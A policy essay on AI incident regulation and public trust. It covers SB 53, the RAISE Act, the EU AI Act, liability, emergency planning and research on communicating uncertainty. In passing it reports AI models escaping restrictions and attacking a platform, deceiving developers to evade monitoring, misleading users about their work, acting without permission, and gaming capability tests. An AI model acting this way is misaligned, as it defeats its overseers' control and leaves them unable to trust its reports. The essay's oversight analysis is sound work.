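Litigation is easier for the public to follow than the earlier stages. Anyone can read a complaint, attend most hearings and check what the judge decides. If the parties settle, though, the public may never learn which allegations were true.

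### Why the state relied on older laws

Neither of Bonta's two claims is brought under SB 53, California's law for frontier developers. SB 53 could still be relevant, since the Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a breach of another law as an unlawful business practice.

The attack fits SB 53 badly. Since January 2026 the law has required developers to report "critical safety incidents", which fall into four groups:

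- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage to property;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

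The Hugging Face attack killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the last group could plausibly include it, and OpenAI's lawyers could dispute nearly every word of that group's definition. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that after the attack the company asked for the law to go further, with an amendment requiring developers to monitor models in training or testing for attempts to get past other organisations' security.

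SB 53 also makes the biggest developers obey their own published safety frameworks. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of breaking this rule when it released a model with a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI disputed the accusation. California's complaint alleges that the company failed to follow its internal policies before the Hugging Face attack. Such a failure could also breach SB 53 if those policies were part of its published framework.

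Holding companies to their own promises makes those promises more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers* explains that a company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Citizens can compare the two versions, but the law doesn't let anyone veto the change.

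### Who must report what, and to whom

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is modelled partly on SB 53. The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for signatories of the Code of Practice |
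| Who receives the report | California Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What the public sees | A yearly summary without company names, from 2027 | A yearly report from the new office | No general right to see the reports |
| Whistleblower protection | Safety staff who go to managers or the authorities | None of its own; general state employment law applies | EU whistleblower directive |
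| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines by the kind of harm. Companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. They must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident.

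All these reporting deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of an incident or determines that one has happened, so a company that monitors its models badly gets more time to report. Even a 72-hour deadline would have been too late to stop the Hugging Face attack, which was over in about 60 hours. These reports are mainly useful for learning from an incident and preventing the next one.

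California exempts individual incident reports from its public records law, which limits how much they can do for public trust. A citizen has no right to find out whether OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack. Some secrecy is reasonable, but an annual summary that lists "three incidents" without naming anyone won't help people decide which company to trust. SB 53 does let members of the public report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services themselves.

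State lawmakers are still changing the rules. New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the governor negotiated them down to the present amounts. Illinois passed a law in 2026 that requires outside safety audits. KTVU reports that after the Hugging Face attack, the lawmakers who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws jointly asked AI companies to agree on a safety pact because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

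Some federal politicians want to override state AI laws. In June 2025 congressional Republicans were proposing a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, according to Semafor's *California governor Gavin Newsom seeks AI guardrails* (2025). That attempt failed in July. Supporters tried again in November through the annual defence bill, and 36 state attorneys general opposed it, according to *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). In December Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and the main federal bills now before Congress would leave stronger state laws in place.

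### Employees who report dangers

Outsiders rarely see what happens inside an AI company, so most serious failures will come to light only if employees can report them safely. California already protected workers who reported a breach of the law, and SB 53 extends this protection to those who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken. This matters because much of what could go badly wrong with AI doesn't yet break any rule. The largest developers must also give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally and tell them each month what the company is doing about those concerns.

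SB 53 protects only employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer who discovers a problem might not qualify. It covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company, but not to journalists or outside safety organisations. Some of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn say the company faulted them for their contacts with such organisations, and the law would probably not protect those contacts.

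European law is broader. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it protects contractors as well as employees. It can also protect someone who goes to the press if the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. The EU AI Office also accepts anonymous tips. But many safety staff at the main developers work in California, where European employment protection is unlikely to help them.

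### Do these duties make companies more secretive?

One objection to tough enforcement is that it punishes honesty. California's lawsuit draws on incidents that OpenAI disclosed voluntarily, and other companies may decide to publish less or avoid looking for problems. This is a real danger, particularly with problems that only the company would ever know about.

A company's financial incentive to hide an incident depends on the size of the fine and the chance of getting caught. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will find out. Under SB 53, with a maximum fine of $1 million, hiding the incident would cost it up to $500,000 on average, which is probably much less than it would lose in lawsuits and customers by reporting it. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, or $1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of $40 billion, so the average cost could be as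 high as $600 million. On these figures, SB 53 gives a dishonest company little reason to report, although being caught in a cover-up would also damage its reputation.

Aviation offers another way to encourage reports. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system where US pilots and other staff can report near misses. The aviation regulator generally doesn't fine or suspend people for unintentional violations if they report them within ten days. This protection excludes accidents and crimes. AI regulators could similarly treat a company leniently if it promptly reported a near miss, and harshly if it hid one. But NASA passes on the lessons without naming the people involved, whereas the public needs to know which AI company keeps having near misses.

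Voluntary disclosure, the alternative to legal duties, has a poor record. If companies often disclosed breakouts late, and sometimes only after outsiders found them, legal duties can't be the main reason they stay silent.

SB 53 largely avoids the other common objection, that paperwork burdens small firms most because they can't afford a compliance department. Its computing threshold excludes most small firms, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. A stronger version is that a single incident could soon require three reports to three authorities with different deadlines. SB 53 partly addresses this by letting California accept equivalent federal reports, but no federal system for such reports exists yet.

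### Harm that no company can pay for

Even a perfect court can't make a company pay more than it has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the economist Steven Shavell (1986) showed that this limit weakens a company's reasons to be careful before anything goes wrong.

Suppose a precaution costs c and reduces the probability of a disaster by d. If the disaster would do H of damage, the precaution is worth taking for society when

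c < dH

A company with assets of A can lose at most A, so if A is smaller than H, the precaution is worth taking for the company only when

c < dA

The company from the discussion of the White House accord, worth $1 trillion and risking a $10 trillion disaster, has reason to spend only a tenth of what society would want on precautions. For example, a precaution that reduces the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 saves society $5 billion on average, but saves the company only $500 million. If the precaution costs $2 billion, a company that cares only about money will skip it.

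Higher fines don't help once they exceed what the company can pay. Shareholders don't make up the difference, because they can lose only what they invested. If the disaster kills most of the potential plaintiffs and judges, there may be nobody to bring or hear the case.

**Strict liability** makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if nobody can prove it was careless. Courts already apply it to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. It would suit AI in one respect, because outsiders struggle to show what a careful developer would have done. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software and apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, similarly won't require people injured by a defective AI product to prove negligence. But those rules wouldn't cover harm from a model that escaped before its release, and strict liability doesn't increase the assets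 a company has to pay with.

Compulsory insurance would increase the money available to pay claims against a company. Insurers could also charge careless developers higher premiums, which would give them a reason to improve before a disaster. But insurers have to estimate the risk to set those premiums, and there have been no AI catastrophes to learn from. The losses may also be too large to insure. The non-profits' complaint cites a stock-market filing in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

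Taxpayers in the United States and Japan bear much of the risk of the worst nuclear accidents, whoever is legally responsible. US reactor owners must together provide about $16 billion of cover, and federal law limits their liability to that amount. Japan set no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, but this made little difference after Fukushima. The government put the total cost at 21.5 trillion yen in 2016, almost $190 billion at the time, and by then it had taken control of the plant's owner, TEPCO, to keep it from collapsing.

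**Extra damages for small incidents** might let courts charge a company in advance for a catastrophe it could not fully pay for, as Gabriel Weil proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Suppose a company's work carries a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion disaster, and the company could pay only $1 trillion. The unpaid $9 trillion averages $900 million a year. If the company also causes three small incidents a year that resemble the feared disaster, courts could add $300 million to the damages for each.

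This is a clever solution, but a judge would have to choose the 1 in 10,000 figure, and experts disagree enormously about such figures. US law also limits punitive damages. Courts normally award them only for malicious or reckless conduct, and in 2003 the Supreme Court indicated that they should rarely exceed nine times the actual harm. If a hack did $10 million of damage, punitive damages would usually be limited to about $90 million.

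**Prior approval** doesn't depend on the company's wealth, because an authority checks the model before anyone gets hurt. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell argued that lawsuits work better when companies understand the risks much better than regulators do, and that they save money because courts act only after harm. Regulation works better when companies couldn't pay for the harm or might escape being sued. For AI catastrophes, developers' superior knowledge favours liability, but they would be able to pay for so little of the harm that liability alone isn't enough. None of the three laws in the table requires a government to approve a model before its release, though some of the bills before Congress would.

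If a model needed approval before release, a citizen could at least check beforehand whether a named authority had approved it. The authority might then have to answer for its mistakes, although US law makes this difficult. In 1984 the Supreme Court rejected claims against the aviation regulator over aircraft it had certified after only spot checks, because Congress had let the agency decide how to inspect them. Four years later the Court let a family sue over a polio vaccine that officials had allegedly licensed without the test data their own rules required. A law that specifies which test results officials must see before approving a model would therefore make it easier to hold them responsible if they approved one without those results.

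## What should authorities tell the public about their plans?

Before an AI emergency, authorities should tell people who will act, what would make them act and how everyone else will be told. Governments have published parts of such plans, mostly for cyberattacks. In experiments, admitting uncertainty usually does little harm to trust, and a confident claim that turns out to be wrong can do more. Many officials still fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less.

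### What a useful plan contains

People who live within about ten miles of a US nuclear power plant receive instructions every year on what to do in an accident. The plant's operator uses criteria set in advance to assign an emergency to one of four public classes, from an "unusual event" up to a "general emergency", and has 15 minutes to notify state and local authorities. In a general emergency, the operator recommends that people nearby leave or stay indoors, and sirens or phone alerts prompt them to check for instructions.

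A comparable plan for AI would state:

- who is responsible, down to the office that takes the decision at a weekend;
- which warning signs trigger action, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's computers;
- what action follows, such as shutting the model down or disconnecting a power grid from it;
- what officials don't know, and what would change their minds;
- how people will learn of an emergency, including when the internet is down.

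A public plan that lists warning signs and commits the authority to act on them helps people prepare and makes the authority easier to judge. If one of the signs appears and the authority doesn't act, outsiders can see that it has broken its word.

If authorities publish the triggers, a developer could train a model to score just below them. Exam boards deal with the same problem by publishing the syllabus but not the questions. Authorities could likewise announce that a certain ability in biology triggers a halt, but keep the test secret.

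### Plans and exercises so far

The US government held its first exercise on an AI security incident in June 2024. More than 50 experts worked through a simulated attack on an AI-enabled system, according to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) drew on the exercise for a guide, published in January 2025, on how companies can share information about such incidents. The guide is useful to responders but contains little about when the public would be told of an incident.

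A broader US plan covers cyberattacks of every kind. Since 2016 the government has graded them from white to black, where black means an imminent threat to essential services over wide areas, to the government's stability or to American lives. The FBI leads the pursuit of the attackers, and CISA leads the effort to help victims. *The US has drawn up emergency plans*, a Newsweek report reposted by seemorerocks, describes plans for a black-level attack and warnings that AI increasingly lets hackers outpace defenders. The public can therefore know what would trigger a response and which agencies would lead it. But the scale grades harm that is happening or about to happen, so it wouldn't prompt anyone to act when a test shows that an unreleased model could carry out such an attack.

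In June 2026 US officials ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its Claude Mythos and Fable models because they feared hackers would use them to find and exploit security flaws. Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and British customers lost access without warning. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* calls the legal grounds for such orders "muddled and fragmented". The government used export controls, which are designed to keep technology from foreigners and include no test for when a model is too dangerous to run.

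Britain publishes a lot about warning signs. The government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes how AISI tracks early signs that models can act on their own, which it had then seen only in controlled experiments. These signs become triggers for action only when someone decides at what point the government would act. Officials also run exercises, which Peter Wallich, a former AISI adviser who helped prepare the government for advanced AI, discusses in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. The government can send a loud alert to nearly every mobile phone, and it tested this nationwide in 2023 and 2025. But an AI-enabled attack could knock out the phone network, which is one reason the government advises households to keep a battery or wind-up radio.

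Under the EU's AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can send the EU AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. In 2025, EU governments also agreed on a plan for large cyberattacks that sets out which national and European bodies coordinate the response.

A good plan also limits what officials may do. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* notes that many US states let governors declare an emergency over almost any "man-made" event that threatens life or property, and then suspend regulations or commandeer private property. The institute, a libertarian think tank, wants legislators to require objective findings first, and to set the scope and length of the powers before anyone is tempted to abuse them. Several states set such limits only after Covid-19. Pennsylvania's voters, for example,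 capped emergency declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them.

Objective findings about a misbehaving AI system could take weeks to reach, so a state could let a governor act on weaker evidence for a few days and require much stronger evidence for an extension.

AI companies are planning too, but in private. In October 2026 Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were working through what would happen after a disaster (reposted by Ya Libnan as *AI companies plot “the day after”*, 2026). They thought the most likely disaster was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. The planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress, whose laws after a disaster could decide the companies' future. OpenAI said its exercises cover a range of scenarios that it doesn't regard as inevitable. If the companies have worked out which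 services would fail first, hospitals and water companies need to know at least as much as Congress does.

### How British officials reassured people about beef

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease that spread among British cattle in the 1980s through feed made from animal remains. In 1989 a scientific working party told the government that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, but that the implications would be extremely serious if this was wrong. Ministers stressed the reassurance rather than the warning. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. That month, the public learned that a cat had died of a similar disease, a sign that BSE might cross between species.

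On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that BSE had probably infected people. In the end 178 people died of the human form of the disease, and Britain slaughtered more than four million cattle.

The BSE Inquiry, led by the judge Lord Phillips, concluded that ministers hadn't lied, because they sincerely believed the risk to humans was remote. Its *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) also found that officials hadn't hidden the growing scientific knowledge about the disease. But they kept repeating that beef was safe and didn't tell the public that BSE had come to look more likely to infect humans. The inquiry called this campaign of reassurance a mistake and said the public felt betrayed when the truth came out.

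If officials call beef safe when they think the risk is tiny, and still call it safe after their estimate has risen tenfold, people can't tell from the word that anything has changed. An agency overseeing AI could avoid this by reporting changes in its estimates. It can say that it now thinks a certain danger is more likely than it did in June, even if the test that led to the change has to stay secret.

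Phillips concluded that trust requires openness, that openness requires admitting uncertainty, and that the public can be relied on to respond rationally. The new Food Standards Agency, which took over food safety from the ministry that also promoted farming, pledged never again to withhold vital information about food risks. According to Just Food, it added, "And when there is uncertainty and risk, we say so." Its board also meets in public, so people can see whether it keeps the pledge. But an inquiry into one disaster can't show that openness raises trust, and transparency mostly failed to raise trust in the experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea.

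### Does admitting uncertainty lower trust?

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, some participants read that an estimated 1,484,000 people in Britain were unemployed. Others also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Other participants read about the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Everyone then rated how far they trusted the number and the people who produced it.

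The table shows the combined results of the four experiments, in standard deviations, compared with giving a number alone.

| How the text expressed uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| As a range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| As a statement in words | −0.55 | −0.21 |

Giving a range barely reduced trust in the source, while a vague statement of uncertainty reduced it somewhat. One experiment used figures on immigration, which divides the British public. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less to begin with, but they reacted to the uncertainty as everyone else did.

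The researchers then tested a live BBC News article with 1,531 readers. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made readers see the rate as less certain, but had no detectable effect on their trust in the rate or in the statisticians. These readers already trusted the statisticians a lot, so the result may not apply to an institution that people distrust.

It makes sense to rely less on a figure that is less certain than it looked. The effect of the vague statement is more worrying, because it also reduced trust in the people who produced the figure.

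Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of Covid-19 (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, and some saw a range of 10% to 34%. The range slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source. A second study, with 2,309 people in Britain, found much the same for forecasts of future deaths. But Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment by other researchers in which a range around predicted Covid-19 deaths lowered trust in scientists.

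Forecasts are the closest match to AI risk, so this disagreement matters. The ranges in these experiments were also fairly narrow. People might take a range as wide as "between 1% and 50%" as an admission of ignorance, and they would be mostly right. Overseers can give honest ranges for things they measure, such as how quickly a model's abilities are growing. For the chance of a catastrophe, explaining who disagrees and why would be more informative.

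Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed 10,800 people in the US and Britain different headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This weakens one argument for keeping quiet about the worst risks, which is that discussing them distracts people from present harms. But the experiment measured worry rather than trust, so it doesn't show whether such messages would make people trust the authorities who send them.

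### What happened when Covid-19 advice changed

Being honest about uncertainty may help most later, when the facts change. In November 2020, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues asked 328 British adults to imagine a government announcement about a new vaccine (*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, 2022). Half heard that it was 60% effective and would let the government lift restrictions. The rest heard that it was 50% to 70% effective, that the data didn't allow a more precise figure, and that restrictions might end. Both groups trusted the speaker equally.

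Everyone then read that the best research put the figure nearer 40%. Trust fell in both groups, but it fell by 0.34 standard deviations more among those who had heard the confident version. The cautious speaker lost less trust even though the 40% figure was outside the range they had given. The experiment can't show whether the range, the explanation or the modest tone protected the cautious speaker, because the announcement combined all three. The announcements were also imaginary, and people may respond differently to a year of real ones.

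Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* describes a larger set of experiments by Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues, with more than 13,000 Danish and American participants. Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks did make people less willing to take it, but it increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make people any more willing, and it lowered trust and encouraged conspiracy theories.

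Persuasion can still win support in the short term. The Communication Initiative summarises two British experiments, one of them with 2,928 adults, that compared persuasive messages with balanced ones that included harms and uncertainties. People trusted both kinds of message about equally when the subject was vaccines. They trusted the balanced message more when it was nuclear power, but those who read the persuasive one were more likely to vote for nuclear power. A government that wants immediate public support for AI therefore has a reason to choose persuasion, though the public may trust later governments less as a result.

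Some people who felt badly informed during the pandemic came to doubt other vaccines too. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people who were hesitant about Covid-19 vaccines. Almost 35% reported that what scientists and politicians told them had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Most of that group blamed communication they couldn't understand, and about 61% felt that important information was missing. The respondents were explaining their own attitudes, which people don't always do accurately.

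Results also mattered. *Public trust in the Government to control the spread of COVID-19* reports that trust in the government's handling of the virus rose in England around the time of the first vaccinations, although a lockdown began in the same period.

### What leaders and companies promised in autumn 2026

A statement is useful evidence about an authority if people can later find out whether it was true. The main promises of autumn 2026 vary a lot by this standard.

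| Promise | What a citizen could check |
|---|---|
| Trump: the government will watch AI closely through the Department of Justice | Very little without a named unit or a list of cases |
| Burnham: AISI will publish proposed international standards | Whether they appear before the G20 meets in Miami |
| Burnham: the government will publish a National Cyber Action Plan | Whether it appears on 9 December |
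| Burnham: Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety | Whether G20 leaders sign one at their summit on 27–28 November 2027 |
| OpenAI: training will resume only when it is confident in new safeguards | Very little unless someone publishes what changed |
| OpenAI: it won't release GPT-6.1 Astra | Whether it does, and how later models score on the tests this one failed |

In mid-September Trump called fears of AI a "hoax". Later that month he told the United Nations that the US would encourage the technology and "not rein it in", according to LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) also quotes his post that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the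 US far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he said AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the US opposed robust regulation.

Trump has been consistent about wanting to beat China, and a president can reasonably avoid frightening people about something uncertain. But calling a risk a hoax goes further than British ministers went over beef. His later position is milder but just as hard to check, since he could cite it to defend signing or vetoing almost any AI bill.

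Trump's government made a more concrete commitment in September, when President Xi Jinping visited Washington. It agreed with China to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Citizens could ask who staffs the channel, what counts as an incident and whether the two sides have tested it. Within days, Trump played down the agreement, asking why he would want to do anything with China while America was leading.

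By contrast, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned a committee of MPs on 30 November of a "tipping point" at which AI might improve itself without human direction, and called for four international guardrails. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists them: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and the public can be confident that AI is a force for good.

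The first three describe things overseers could test, but the fourth is about how people feel, and a government could achieve it with a good advertising campaign.

Burnham's statement handles uncertainty well. He had AISI publish its briefing letter to him, so people could compare his speech with his experts' advice. The institute wrote that it was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. He was less careful about cyberattacks. He told MPs that Britain's cyber security centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, but he gave no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell whether attacks or reporting increased.

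A summit a year away is also slow if the tipping point is as close as Burnham thinks. More than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, had already backed a plan led by Norway and Finland for global rules. LBC reports that a former minister criticised Burnham for not joining them.

In late September, OpenAI announced that it had paused training and testing of its most advanced models after one found a gap in its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. According to Israel National News, the company said it would resume "only when we are confident" that it had better safeguards. This makes clear that OpenAI will decide when to resume, but it gives no standard for judging the safeguards. OpenAI could have named the test that a model had to pass, or asked an outside assessor to confirm that the gap was closed.

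The second announcement was more informative because it gave readers two specific faults to look for in later models. OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained that the model was more likely than its predecessor to mislead users about what it had done, and that it sometimes went ahead with a task without permission, as Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports. The company announced this the day before its annual developer conference, InfoCom notes, when it would normally want something new to show.

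### Warnings that people can't act on

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government introduced a colour-coded scale of terrorist threat. For nine years it never fell below yellow, the middle of five levels, and it rarely came with advice on what to do. In 2011 the government replaced it with alerts that describe the threat as far as possible, suggest what people can do and have an expiry date.

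Research on health and safety messages supports the change. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined results from 127 papers and found that frightening messages generally influence people, by 0.29 standard deviations on average. The messages worked better when they also told people how to protect themselves.

Among AI risks, cyberattacks are the easiest for the public to prepare for. Households can store water, keep some cash and agree on a way to confirm that a panicked phone call comes from a relative. Nobody can prepare at home for losing control of AI, but a warning about that risk can still be useful because people can vote, write to their representatives and ask why a plan names a trigger but no action to follow it. Authorities who issue such a warning should say which decision is coming and who will make it.

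### Warnings from people who sell the product

A company that calls its model dangerous is also telling customers that it is powerful. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is dangerous. If the company would issue a warning 90% of the time when the model was dangerous and 60% of the time when it wasn't, a warning should raise the reader's estimate only to 60%. If the company would cancel a launch 50% of the time when the model was dangerous and 5% of the time when it wasn't, a cancellation should raise the estimate from 50% to about 91%. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was better evidence of danger than a warning, although a company still benefits somewhat from looking careful when it cancels.

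Anthropic listed "existential risks to humanity" among the main risks in the prospectus for its share sale, according to *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* (Tom's Hardware). This seems unlikely to be advertising, but Anthropic's lawyers had good reason to include it whatever its scientists thought, because investors can sue a company that leaves out an important risk.

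Forecasts with dates are easier to judge. Many industry insiders told Axios in October 2026 that they expected a major AI incident within six to twelve months. By October 2027 the public will know whether the insiders were right, but Axios didn't name them, so people won't know whose next forecast to believe.

### What to keep secret, and who should check

Some evidence about AI has to stay secret, and officials can use that secrecy to hide their own failings. One remedy is for an intermediary with security clearance to read the secret material and tell the public whether officials are describing it fairly.

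The US has used an independent body to check officials' claims about secret surveillance. After Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the government was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, officials defended the programme as vital against terrorism. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small federal body with access to classified files, examined the cases they cited. In January 2014 it reported that it had found no threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome. Citizens couldn't see the files, but they learned that independent people had seen them and disagreed with the officials.

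A cleared intermediary for AI would need members who understand both the models and the secrets, and few such people work outside the companies. It would also need protection from the officials it checks. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the Democratic members of the privacy board, leaving it with too few members to take formal decisions. In Britain, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee needs the prime minister's clearance to publish. Boris Johnson received its report on Russian interference in October 2019 but didn't clear it before that December's election, and voters first saw it in July 2020. An AI intermediary would need a legal right to publish its conclusions by a fixed date, with only the dangerous details removed.
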